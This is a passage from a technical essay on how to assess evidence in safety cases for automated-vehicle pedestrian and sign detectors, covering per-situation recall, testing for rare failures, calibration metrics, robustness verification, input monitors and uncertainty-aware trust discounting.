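4. The method combines the situations into one overall figure, weighted by how often each occurs. It does this in Subjective Logic, a calculus that keeps track of uncertainty alongside belief and disbelief.

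| Situation | People present | People found | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The formula is useful when data are extremely scarce. The images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. A plain calculation gives a recall of zero, while CUBICS gives 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, which means that almost nothing is known about the recall. Herd and colleagues also checked the method on an artificial system with eight situations whose failure rates they had set. After 5,000 simulated cycles, the estimates had approached the true rates but remained least certain for the rarest situations.

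For all people combined, CUBICS gives the same recall as the pooled count, 0.653, but about 21 times as much uncertainty. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the ratio is between 15 and 25. With the higher uncertainty for people, the formula in step 2 gives about 1,150 people instead of 24,650, and a margin of about 2.8 percentage points instead of 0.6.

Herd and colleagues attribute the difference to situations with few examples and to uncertainty about how often each situation occurs, and conclude that relying on the pooled figure can lead to overconfidence. But if the 24,650 people were independent and came from the same mix of conditions as in real use, the narrow margin would be correct for average recall, however much recall varied between situations. The more serious problem is that average recall is the wrong measure. People in fog at dawn or dusk make up less than 0.1% of the total, so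 the detector could miss every one of them without visibly changing the average.

### How far to believe the fog result

Twenty-two people is a small sample, but the result is extreme. If recall in fog were 0.653, a test on 22 independent people would yield five or fewer detections about once in 18,000 attempts. A standard 95% interval for the true recall runs from 0.08 to 0.45. Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn or dusk as a case in which recall "appears adequate" but uncertainty is high, which does not fit their own estimate of 0.25. They give sounder practical advice when they say the result would justify keeping the system out of such conditions or giving priority to further testing there.

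These calculations treat each person as a separate trial, but people in the same image share the same fog, light and lens dirt. The test set has 24,650 people in at most 10,000 images, an average of at least about 2.5 per image. At that rate, the 22 people would come from at most nine images, and one bad image of a crowd could account for many of the misses. Before concluding anything about fog, a reviewer should ask how many images and separate drives the figure is based on.

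The result also depends on the conditions being labelled correctly. To imitate labelling errors, Herd and colleagues moved detections from clear days into rarer situations. They found that even small amounts of error visibly changed the estimate for fog at dawn, but that the ranking of the situations stayed the same at realistic error rates. If 1% of the people seen on clear days were wrongly labelled as fog at dawn, the measured recall for that group would rise from 23% to about 50%. Its uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.03, because the group would appear to contain 64 people.

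Choosing the situations is harder. Herd and colleagues assume a constant failure rate within each one, but acknowledge that failures may cluster in a smaller group, such as people in dark clothing at night. In the IIHS trials, two cars failed to slow for a dummy wearing reflective strips. A developer who divided the data by weather and time of day would have averaged such pedestrians with everyone else. But dividing the data by more conditions soon leaves too few people in each situation. Ten conditions with two values each give 1,024 situations, with an average of 24 people in each, about as many as in the fog.

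Plain recall figures like these also don't reflect how far away the missed people were, so a recall of 0.65 in clear daylight may or may not be as alarming as it sounds. To find out, a developer would have to repeat the analysis for people within the stopping distance, and the test set contains even fewer of them.

### Collecting rare cases without distorting the test

Fog at dawn or dusk is so rare in this dataset that a representative sample would need about 1.1 million people to include 1,000 in those conditions. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a common one with mild consequences. Waiting for rare cases is impractical, so developers collect hard cases on purpose.

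This improves what they know about fog but spoils the plain average, because the test set now contains far more fog than the road does. The remedy is to calculate recall separately for each situation s and weight it by w_s, the share of real encounters that occur there:

$$R = \sum_s w_s R_s.$$

The weights have to come from a record of real use, because a deliberately enriched test set can't supply them. They also vary by region. In a region where 5% of pedestrians appear in fog at dawn or dusk, the detector's overall recall would be about 0.63 instead of 0.65. That the change is so small is a reason to set a separate limit for each situation, as Schnitzer and colleagues do for their train.

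Abrecht and colleagues accept test sets that are not representative of the domain, such as sets built to examine robustness. Problems arise when a safety case uses one set to measure both the overall miss rate and performance on difficult images. A set of deliberately difficult images gives little evidence of the overall miss rate, and a representative set does not show much about how the network handles difficult images.

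Collecting hard cases also requires knowing which cases are hard. Feng Guo, a data scientist at Virginia Tech, calls the choice of scenarios one of the key questions in testing automated vehicles (*Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles*, 2026). *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty that statistics can express from complete ignorance of something relevant. ISO 21448 calls for an argument that unknown triggering conditions are sufficiently unlikely, but Burton and McDermid note that it gives no guidance on how to set a numerical limit for them.

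Statistics offers a rough guide to how much a test has left out. The Good–Turing estimate, named after two British wartime codebreakers, says that the probability of meeting a new kind of thing next is approximately

$$\frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{number of observations}}.$$

If testers sorted 15,000 signs by appearance and found 30 kinds that occurred only once, about 0.2% of future signs would be of a kind absent from the test. That is ten times the permitted miss rate. The network might recognise most of these signs, but the test would contain no direct evidence that it does. The estimate depends on what the testers count as a kind, so it is better used to warn that the test is incomplete than to prove that it is complete.

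### What simulated images can add

Simulators can produce fog on demand and let developers test dangerous situations without risking injury. Simon Burton, writing for the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), considers simulation and tests of single components best for rare or dangerous cases. Tests on real roads are more likely to reveal common problems and problems that arise when all the parts work together. Burton adds that developers must validate a simulator before using its results to justify less road testing.

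If the miss rate on simulated images differs from the real one by d, more simulated images reduce the sampling error but leave d unchanged. SMIRK's final test had enough images to make the sampling error in overall recall negligible, but all of them were simulated. The score is excellent evidence of how well SMIRK detects pedestrians in that simulator. A developer would need roughly as many real encounters to show that d is smaller than the braking aid's target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ as to test the target directly.

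Real images can have the same fault. Abrecht and colleagues mention differences in cameras, image processing and regions as reasons why test data may not match the images the network receives in use. A developer who changes the camera late in a project may make a representative test set unrepresentative.

Simulation is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often they cause misses. When the network fails in simulated fog, developers can look for the same failure in real fog, but after a success they still have to check whether the network responds to real fog in the same way.

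### Failure rates too low to test

The rule of 3/p requires a lot of driving when the target concerns whole vehicles. Burton uses an average of 3.85 million kilometres between collisions, taken from German crash statistics. An automated vehicle has to drive 11.6 million kilometres without a collision to support that figure at 95% confidence. Burton writes that the count starts again from zero after every change to the function or its environment.

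Deaths are rarer still. Gardner Business Media's *Years of Testing Needed to Prove Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that American drivers have about one death per 100 million miles, and that RAND, an American research institute, found that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no worse. By 2015, Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles, too few to compare them with human drivers on injuries or deaths.

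*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives smaller distances, assuming a speed of 30 miles per hour. It gives 30 million miles for a target of one fatal error in a million hours, and 30 billion if the vehicle is to be a thousand times safer. These distances correspond to 1/p hours of driving rather than 3/p. A system exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of driving 1/p hours without a failure, so even driving these distances without one would leave considerable doubt.

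Measuring the death rate takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate. In an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Derek Jones accepted RAND's calculation that 100 cars driving day and night would need 400 years, but asked why the fleet should be so small, since 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would need only 14 years.

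A larger fleet shortens the wait. However, Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Few developers would leave a network unchanged for 14 years. The test would also expose the public to the risk it is meant to measure. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, about 96 people would die before the test ended.

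In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the same argument about aircraft software that may fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours. By the rule of 3/p, one copy would have to run for about 340,000 years without failing to demonstrate that rate. Butler and Finelli also argued that combining several separately written programs would not solve the problem, because no feasible test can establish that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

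Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics, which treat the unknown failure rate λ as something to hold beliefs about. Suppose an observer starts with no preference for any rate and then sees t hours without a failure. The probability of another t hours without one is

$$\int_0^\infty t\,e^{-\lambda t}\cdot e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{2}.$$

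A thousand hours without failure justify even odds that the next thousand will also pass without failure, but they don't justify confidence in the next million unless the observer already had good reasons for it.

Counting near misses can provide more evidence from each kilometre. Burton suggests extreme value theory, which estimates the frequency of rare events from less extreme, more common ones. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* objects that the relation between near accidents and accidents probably does not hold in difficult, rare cases. This objection is strong for perception. Late detections produce many near misses, but never detecting a pedestrian is a different kind of failure, and the number of late detections may give no indication of how common it is.

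### Starting from what is already known

If testing alone cannot show a very low failure rate, a developer can try to combine test results with other reasons for confidence. Ordinary Bayesian statistics require a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test, and the result may depend on details of the prior that nobody can defend. In conservative Bayesian inference, developed largely at City, University of London, the reviewer states only one or two beliefs about the failure rate. The method then finds the prior that agrees with those beliefs but gives the most pessimistic answer.

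Suppose a reviewer believes with probability θ that the braking aid misses at most ε of signs, and wants to know whether it misses at most the permitted share p*, where p* is larger than ε. The most pessimistic prior puts the favourable belief exactly at ε and the rest just above p*. In both places, the result of the test does as little as possible to help the claim. After n encounters without a miss, the reviewer's confidence in the claim is at least

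$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p^*)^n}.$$

With p* = 2 × 10⁻⁴ and ε a tenth of that, the number of encounters needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on θ.

| Confidence before the test that at most 1 sign in 50,000 is missed | Encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28,600 |
| 50% | 16,400 |
| 80% | 8,700 |
| 90% | 4,200 |
| 95% | 0 |

The number of encounters needed depends heavily on the prior belief. Someone who begins with an even chance needs slightly more than the 15,000 of the simple rule. Someone who begins at 90% needs fewer than a third as many, and someone who begins at 95% needs no test.

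If the test set contains a single miss, the most pessimistic prior then places the favourable belief on a miss rate of exactly zero. The miss rules out that rate, so no confidence remains. To continue, the reviewer has to defend a further belief, that the miss rate is at least some small positive value. This is easy to accept for a neural network, since hardly anyone expects one to be perfect, but the exact value affects the answer.

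Butler and Finelli's conclusion still holds under this method. If the limit is one failure in a billion hours, a reviewer who is already 90% sure that the rate is ten times lower than that needs about 830 million hours without a failure. The simple rule requires 3.6 times as many hours, but neither amount of testing is possible before release.

For deep classifiers, the difficulty is justifying the prior belief. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Xingyu Zhao, Alec Banks and colleagues combine partial knowledge from development and verification with failure-free operation to calculate the worst case. But a reviewer who bases the prior on high test recall, then updates it with the same test, counts the evidence twice. A simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning, such as one that only stops the vehicle, may be a better source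 of confidence. Engineers can verify it by conventional methods, and the resulting confidence applies to the combined system, not to the network.

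## Judging mitigations whose settings have no single correct value

Testing before release can't establish very low failure rates, so developers also rely on other mitigations. They adjust confidence scores to match the actual success rate, check that small changes to an image do no harm, monitor for unfamiliar inputs, and try to explain the network's output. Each of these requires someone to choose a setting, and a different choice can turn a poor result into a good one. A reviewer therefore needs to know who chose the setting, why, and whether they had seen the result first.

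### Whether a confidence of 0.8 means 80%

A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the boxes to which it gives a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester takes a set of detections, marks each as correct or not, sorts them into B bins by confidence, and calculates

$$ECE = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|c_b - a_b\right|.$$

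Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b, n is the total, c_b is the average confidence in the bin and a_b is the share that are correct.

Suppose a detector makes 100 detections with a confidence of 0.8, of which 90 are correct, and 100 with a confidence of 0.9, of which 80 are correct. It is more confident about the group in which it makes more mistakes. With a bin for each group, the error is

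$$0.5 \times |0.8 - 0.9| + 0.5 \times |0.9 - 0.8| = 0.10.$$

With one bin for all 200, the average confidence is 0.85 and the share correct is also 0.85, so the error is zero.

Using many bins causes the opposite problem. If a bin contains ten detections from a perfectly calibrated detector, each with a confidence of 0.8, the share that are correct will differ from 0.8 by about 0.10 on average, by chance. *CalArena* (2026), a comparison of calibration methods, uses 15 bins, and *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) uses 20. When the second paper also sorts detections by the position and size of the box, it uses five bins for each of five quantities. That makes 3,125 bins, many of which will be nearly empty. Sorting by position can still be worthwhile, because detectors are generally less well calibrated at the edges of an image than in the middle, according to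 *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). SMIRK's detector also missed the most pedestrians at the edges.

The tester must also decide what counts as correct. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) adjusted the confidence scores of PETR, a camera-based detector, separately for each object class. The calibration error was then 3.0% if a detection only had to match a real object, but 22.9% if the confidence also had to reflect how accurately the detector had placed the box. Under the stricter criterion, a box one metre off should have a confidence of only 0.5.

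Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, found a similar dependence in infrared images of people taken from drones. Of the detections that failed the usual overlap test and had no other person nearby to match, 83.8% passed a test based on the distance between the boxes. For a box 4 pixels wide and 12 high, a shift of 2 pixels sideways and 1 pixel vertically reduces the overlap to 0.30, while their distance-based score is 0.87. Training the detector to match its confidence to the overlap test made its calibration worse. The distance-based test suits a rescue team that needs to know roughly where someone is, but for a car, an error of two pixels may place a distant pedestrian on the pavement instead of in the road.

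The expected calibration error ignores objects that the detector missed, whichever test the developer chooses. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, raised the confidence cut-off step by step and found that the error was lowest when they had discarded almost every detection. A detector that reports one obvious pedestrian and misses nine others can have a calibration error close to zero. Park and colleagues propose a measure that starts from the real objects. A person detected with a confidence of 0.8 adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 to the error, if the detector gives no weight to other classes, and a missed person adds 1. With this measure, the best cut-off was about 0.3 for one detector and 0.5 for another. However, the formula leaves out detections that overlap no real object, so these false detections need a separate measure.

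Confidence scores can also be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. If the developer of the invented detector replaced all 200 confidence scores with 0.85, the calibration error would be zero with any number of bins, but the scores would no longer distinguish a likely pedestrian from an unlikely one. *CalArena* warns that calibration error alone can mislead for this reason. Good calibration on ordinary data also may not hold on difficult data. PETR's error rose from 3.0% to 7.4% when Beemelmanns and colleagues artificially corrupted the images.

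The right settings depend on what the vehicle does with the confidence score. SMIRK compares the score with a cut-off of 0.448 and does not use it again, so a score of 0.9 that should have been 0.8 makes little difference. A car that uses the score to weight camera data against radar data needs good calibration across the whole range. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) notes that expected calibration error remains widely used despite criticism in several papers. This metric can support a safety case if the developer fixes the bins, the test of correctness and the cut-off in advance, and reports missed objects alongside it.

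### How much an image may change

Claims about robustness need a perturbation budget, the largest change to the input that the claim covers. Researchers often limit the change to each pixel. For a classifier f, an image x and a budget ε, the claim is

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_j |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon.$$

Ordinary images store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so a budget of 2/255 allows every value to change by up to two steps.

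An attack-based test searches for a permitted change to the image that makes the network fail. A common method repeatedly adjusts all the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error, and trims any adjustment that exceeds the permitted size. A successful attack refutes the claim that no permitted change makes the network fail, but an unsuccessful one doesn't prove it, because the search may have been too weak.

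Formal verification covers all permitted changes to an image at once. The verifier calculates, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each intermediate value in the network. If the lowest possible score for the correct answer is above the highest possible score for any other, the verifier has proved the claim for that image. If the ranges are too wide to prove this, it splits the problem into smaller cases and continues until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

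Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report progress on this in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table shows four classifiers for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. A developer trained each classifier for a particular budget, using methods that make a proof more likely, and gave the verifier 1,000 seconds per image.

| Budget | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Proved correct under every permitted change | Verifier ran out of time |
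|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

A developer who requires robustness to the larger budget gives up about 26 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, so a larger budget does not automatically make a network safer. The results also don't settle which network is more robust at the smaller budget. More cases have been proved robust for the standard network, but the wide one would lead, 74.6% to 72.6%, if every unfinished case were robust.

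Detectors are harder to verify than classifiers. The competition's detection problem uses a reduced version of YOLOv2, an early relative of SMIRK's detector, on images of 52 by 52 pixels. A full high-definition frame has about 770 times as many pixels. The verifier has to prove that at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence, but this does not rule out new detections of objects that aren't there. *LipSSD* (2026), which tests a way to make detectors more resistant to attacks, describes formal verification of detectors as "not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets". Developers of large detectors therefore depend mainly on attack-based tests.

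Each proof also covers only one image and its close neighbours. The traffic-sign problem in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses three images for each of three networks, with budgets from 1 to 15 steps. One of these networks recognised 96% of German signs but only 82% of Chinese signs from the classes the two countries share. Proofs about small changes to three images would not reveal that difference.

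### Why a pixel budget does not cover fog

Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 40 and the road behind it 100. Fog with a brightness of 200 moves in and lets through half the light. The coat appears at 120 and the road at 150. The coat has changed by 80 steps, ten times the larger budget in the table, so a proof for that budget does not apply.

Raising the budget to 80 would not solve the problem. A budget of 30 already allows an image in which the coat and the road both have a brightness of 70, which makes the pedestrian invisible. The same image could show an empty road, and no network could give the right answer in both cases. A pixel budget allows any pattern of small changes, but fog makes large changes in a regular pattern, and reflective strips, which confused two of the cars in the IIHS trials, make large changes in a few places.

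It is better to describe the change by a quantity specific to it, such as the density of the fog, and to prove the claim for a range of densities. How well the proof applies to real fog then depends on how closely the formula for fog matches it. Ladner and colleagues include two problems of this type. One uses handwritten digits that another network has slanted, and the other uses indoor objects seen by a camera that moves by about 0.01 millimetres or turns by 0.00025 degrees. A camera on a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 0.01 millimetres in less than a millionth of a second.

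Verifiers can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked the required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and solved 3,164 problems, while another tool gave 955 such answers, partly because of a last-minute bug. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports errors in the design and code of earlier tools, and presents a tool that has been formally proved correct. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a result very close to the limit can depend on the hardware and software that run the network. A reviewer should ask whether that hardware and software match what is in the vehicle.

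### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor scores how much the image or the network's internal values differ from the training data. The developer chooses the score at which the monitor gives a warning. The table shows a hypothetical monitor at three settings, tested on 10,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar.

| Setting | Unfamiliar images with a warning | Unfamiliar images without one | False alarms | Share of warnings that are justified |
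|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95 | 5 | 990 | 9% |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 198 | 29% |
| Insensitive | 60 | 40 | 50 | 55% |

The best setting depends on how the car responds to a warning. If it only gives more weight to the radar, it may tolerate the 990 false alarms. If it brakes, even the lowest setting is too sensitive unless the car waits for several warnings in a row, because at ten images a second that setting would produce about 180 false alarms an hour. The share of warnings that are justified also depends on the mix of test images. If half the images had been unfamiliar, 99% of the warnings at the lowest setting would have been justified, although the monitor would be no better.

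Beemelmanns and colleagues adjust the detector's confidence score for each object according to how familiar the object is, rather than giving an all-or-nothing warning. They record how the detector internally represents each object it found correctly in the training data, and fit a probability model to these records. In use, an object counts as unfamiliar if its representation is improbable under this model. They adjusted a camera-based detector on scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the familiarity score reduced the calibration error from 5.1% to 3.6%. On artificially corrupted images, the same combination of methods reduced it only from 7.4% to 7.2%. These figures don't measure how many dangerous errors the score would reveal.

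A network may correctly interpret an image unlike any it has seen. It is more dangerous when the network misreads an image that looks familiar. Abrecht and colleagues point out that many datasets contain no electric scooters, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. If a rider produces internal values in the network close enough to those for a pedestrian, a monitor based on these values probably won't give a warning, and the car may plan for someone moving at walking pace. The relevant figure for a safety case is therefore the share of the network's dangerous errors that trigger a warning in time, which can be much lower than the share of unfamiliar images that do.

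A developer can also monitor the surroundings. The parking system in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* uses measurements of light, rain, fog and speed to check whether the car is within its operational design domain. Software learned some of the rules for this check from simulated drives. As published, these rules can contradict each other. In certain light and fog, one rule places every speed above about 44 km/h outside the domain, while another places speeds above 57 km/h inside it if there is little rain. Someone has to review learned rules before a safety case relies on them.

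### Explanations as evidence

Some explanation methods mark the parts of an image that most influenced an output. Willers and colleagues give the example of gradient-weighted class activation mapping, which calculates how strongly an output of the network responds to each internal feature and produces a heat map of the image. The developer has to choose which layer of the network to examine. Early layers represent fine detail and later ones represent something closer to recognisable objects, so two choices can produce different maps of the same decision.

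Suppose the heat maps for correctly detected pedestrians repeatedly highlight the stripes of a zebra crossing. The developer then has a reason to test the detector on pedestrians away from crossings. If it misses more of them, the recall figures are the evidence of a weakness, and the heat maps helped the developer decide what to test. Willers and colleagues expect such methods to make test results more informative, but not to permit an analytical proof of safety.

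Park and colleagues studied detectors that produce hundreds of candidate boxes per image and refine them through several layers. They applied the final output stage to the earlier layers to track how each candidate's confidence changed. Several boxes often fitted the same object well, but the detector raised the confidence of one and reduced that of the others to almost zero. A low-confidence "person" box may therefore mark a doubtful figure on a billboard, or it may be a spare box around a pedestrian who is definitely there. In the second case, it would be a serious error for a planner to treat the low score as doubt about whether the pedestrian is there.

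They proved, for a simplified case with one object, that training rewards this behaviour, and compared the confidence of the two kinds of box across a test set of 4,000 images. An explanation in a safety case needs this sort of support, rather than a few striking pictures, because a heat map can look convincing without describing how the network works. One check is to replace the network's learned numbers with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it reflects the image more than the network. Another check is to cover the highlighted area and see whether the score falls further than when a random area of the same size is covered. This second check is imperfect because covering part of the image makes it unnatural, which may confuse the network for other reasons.

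Missed pedestrians are especially hard to explain because the network produced no detection. The analyst has to choose a rejected candidate or an image location to explain instead, and the choice affects the explanation.

Some research, including *FAME* (2026), uses formal methods to derive explanations. Such an explanation can identify a small set of pixels that, if left unchanged, guarantee the network's output however the other pixels change within a budget. This makes the explanation more reliable than a heat map, but it has the same limits as other proofs based on a pixel budget.

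### Why the benefits do not add up

The four mitigations produce results with no common unit: a calibration error, a share of images with a proof, a warning rate and a collection of heat maps. Even when two mitigations are measured in the same unit, their separate results do not determine their combined result.

Suppose a car fails to brake in time in 200 of 20,000 test encounters, and mitigations A and B would each halve that number on their own. Their combined effect depends on how much they overlap, as with two checks on the same detector. Using both would leave 100 failures if they prevent the same ones, about 50 if they work independently, and none if they prevent entirely different ones. The parking system's safety model multiplies probabilities when several events must occur together, and experts supply the initial values. Multiplication would give 50 here whether or not the mitigations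 were independent.

The result can also be worse than 100, because mitigations can interfere with each other. Suppose a detector finds a real pedestrian in fog with a confidence of 0.50, and a familiarity score lowers this to 0.40 because foggy images are unusual. If the car still uses SMIRK's cut-off of 0.448, it will ignore the pedestrian. The adjustment may have improved calibration on average while causing a new miss.

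Beemelmanns and colleagues tested two mitigations separately and together, but they measured calibration rather than risk. The table shows the calibration error of a laser-scanner detector on corrupted data.

| Adjustment of confidence scores | Without familiarity score | With familiarity score |
|---|---|---|
| One adjustment for all classes | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| A separate adjustment for each class | 7.1% | 6.9% |

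The familiarity score alone removes 5.7 percentage points of error, and the separate adjustments alone remove 8.6. Together they lower the error only to 6.9%, rather than the 1.4% it would reach if the gains added up. Once each class has its own adjustment, the familiarity score contributes almost nothing. With a different method of adjusting the scores, the gains nearly add up, giving a measured error of 13.0% against an expected 12.9%. Zhang and Su found that their two corrections lowered the error further together than either did alone. Overlap between mitigations therefore has to be measured for the particular combination and settings.

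### An experiment that measures the joint effect

The standard design for such a question is a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the mitigations.

1. The developer fixes all the settings using separate data, including the confidence cut-off, which may need to change after calibration.
2. The team chooses one outcome that matters for safety, such as the share of encounters in which the car fails to brake in time for a pedestrian in its path. It counts unnecessary braking separately.
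3. It runs the same encounters through every version of the system. Three mitigations that can each be on or off give eight versions. If a mitigation changes the training, the team should train each version several times, since results vary between runs.
4. For any two mitigations, it compares the failure rate R with neither, with each alone and with both:

$$I = R_{AB} - R_A - R_B + R_0.$$

If I is zero, the mitigations' combined reduction equals the sum of their separate reductions. In the example with 200 failures, I corresponds to 50 failures if the mitigations work independently and 100 if they prevent the same failures. The team should repeat the comparison for each condition, such as daylight and fog.

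Recorded images are enough to test mitigations that change only the network's output. If a warning makes the car slow down, later images will differ from the recording, so the team needs a simulator or a test track.

Explanation methods don't fit this design directly, because a heat map has no effect while the car is driving. The team can instead give the same test failures to two groups of engineers, only one of which sees the heat maps, and compare the networks they produce.

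If eight versions are too many, the team can test the complete system and three versions that each leave out one mitigation. Comparing them shows what each mitigation adds to the other two. A mitigation that adds nothing in this test may still be useful as a backup, but the developer can't also claim the benefit measured when it was used alone.

Comparing the versions requires a test that produces enough failures. At the aircraft braking aid's limit of one missed sign in 5,000, a test of 20,000 encounters would produce about four misses, too few to compare eight versions. The team could use deliberately difficult encounters, suitably weighted, to identify the most useful combination, but the complete system would still have to pass the direct test on representative encounters.

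## Deciding how far to trust the evidence

A test report may give a detector's recall as 99.5%. Whether that performance is high enough is a separate question from how much confidence to place in the figure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow, and such predictions have come true 95% of the time. That percentage measures how reliable the forecaster is, whatever weather they predict.

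A claim about a perception network often contains a percentage, which people easily confuse with the level of confidence that the claim is true. A developer can also raise that confidence by making a weaker claim. A reviewer therefore needs both the claimed percentage and the confidence level, or at least a reason to believe the claim.

### Turning counts into belief and doubt

Subjective Logic, the calculus that CUBICS uses to combine driving situations, keeps performance and doubt apart. An opinion about a statement consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to one. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, calculate them from r successes and s failures:

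$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}.$$

W is usually 2. With no tests, the opinion is pure uncertainty. With W at 2, nine successes and one failure give a belief of 0.75, a disbelief of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.17. The uncertainty shrinks as tests accumulate.

To get a single expected value, the analyst assigns part of the uncertainty to success. That part is the base rate a, normally one half:

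$$E = b + a\,u.$$

Each opinion also corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. Herd and Burton tested a traffic-sign classifier that recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. The central 95% of the curve for this result covers recall rates from 95.6% to 99.1%.

In this example, the belief of 0.975 is roughly the probability that the classifier will recognise the next sign. A safety case instead needs the confidence that recall meets a given threshold, which is the share of the area under the curve above that threshold. This confidence is about 37% for the claim "recall is at least 98%" and more than 99% for the claim "recall is at least 95%".

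### A good test result that does not support its claim

In *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use the calculus to judge whether a machine learning component meets a safety requirement. They form opinions about the component's properties and about the evidence, then combine these opinions to see how much confidence the evidence justifies.

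Take an invented network with a target recall of 98% and three pieces of evidence:

- The network passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, a recall of 99.5%.
- Someone checks 1,000 of the labels and finds 3 wrong.
- The supplier of the data states that they are 99.5% representative, but offers nothing to support the figure.

Subjective Logic can account for the doubts about the labels and the data. The expected recall is then 98.76%. This is above the target, but the lower confidence bound is below it, so the evidence does not support the claim.

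These results come from trust discounting, a rule that Herd and Burton use to weaken one opinion by doubts about its basis. If t is the belief that the basis is sound, the new opinion is

$$b' = t\,b, \qquad d' = t\,d, \qquad u' = 1 - t\,(b+d).$$

The label check gives t = 997/1,002, or 0.995. One way to represent the supplier's unsupported statement is to set t at 0.99 and count the remaining 0.01 as uncertainty. This opinion has an expected value of 99.5%, the figure the supplier gave.

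| Evidence included | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall | Lower end of the 95% range | Number of tests with the same uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% | 40,000 |
| Tests and label check | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.2% | 395 |
| Tests, label check and supplier's statement | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.3% | 131 |

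The last column shows that, after discounting for both doubts, 40,000 tests leave as much uncertainty as 131 tests with perfect labels and perfectly representative data would. The tests alone made it practically certain that recall is at least 98%, but on the final curve the confidence is about 82%.

Ten times as many tests with the same success rate would leave the lower bound at 96.3%, because almost none of the remaining uncertainty comes from the number of tests. A developer deciding what to do next therefore has more reason to spend money on checking whether the data are representative, which could change the result.

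### How much of the verdict comes from the method

The verdict now depends on a number that nobody has checked. If the supplier had stated 99.95% instead of 99.5%, the same calculation would give a lower bound of 98.0%, right at the target. The supplier could get the claim accepted by stating a higher number, unless a reviewer demands the reasoning behind it.

The expected recall also depends on the base rate. By setting the base rate to one half, the analyst assumes that the network succeeds half the time wherever the evidence can't be trusted, but nothing in the tests favours that value. With a base rate of zero, the expected recall would be 98.0%, and with a base rate equal to the measured recall, it would still be 99.5%.

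A different way of combining the same doubts can reverse the verdict. Suppose "99.5% representative" means that the test covers 99.5% of real encounters. In the worst case, the network fails in all the others, and every wrong label hides a miss. Allowing for chance in both samples, measured recall is at least 99.43% and at most 0.87% of the labels are wrong. Recall in use is then at least

$$0.995 \times (0.9943 - 0.0087) \approx 98.1\%,$$

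so the claim passes. This calculation takes the supplier's figure as true, whereas trust discounting also allows for its being wrong. But the size of that allowance comes from a convention and not from anything known about the supplier. A reviewer would learn more by asking what "representative" means and how the supplier measured it.

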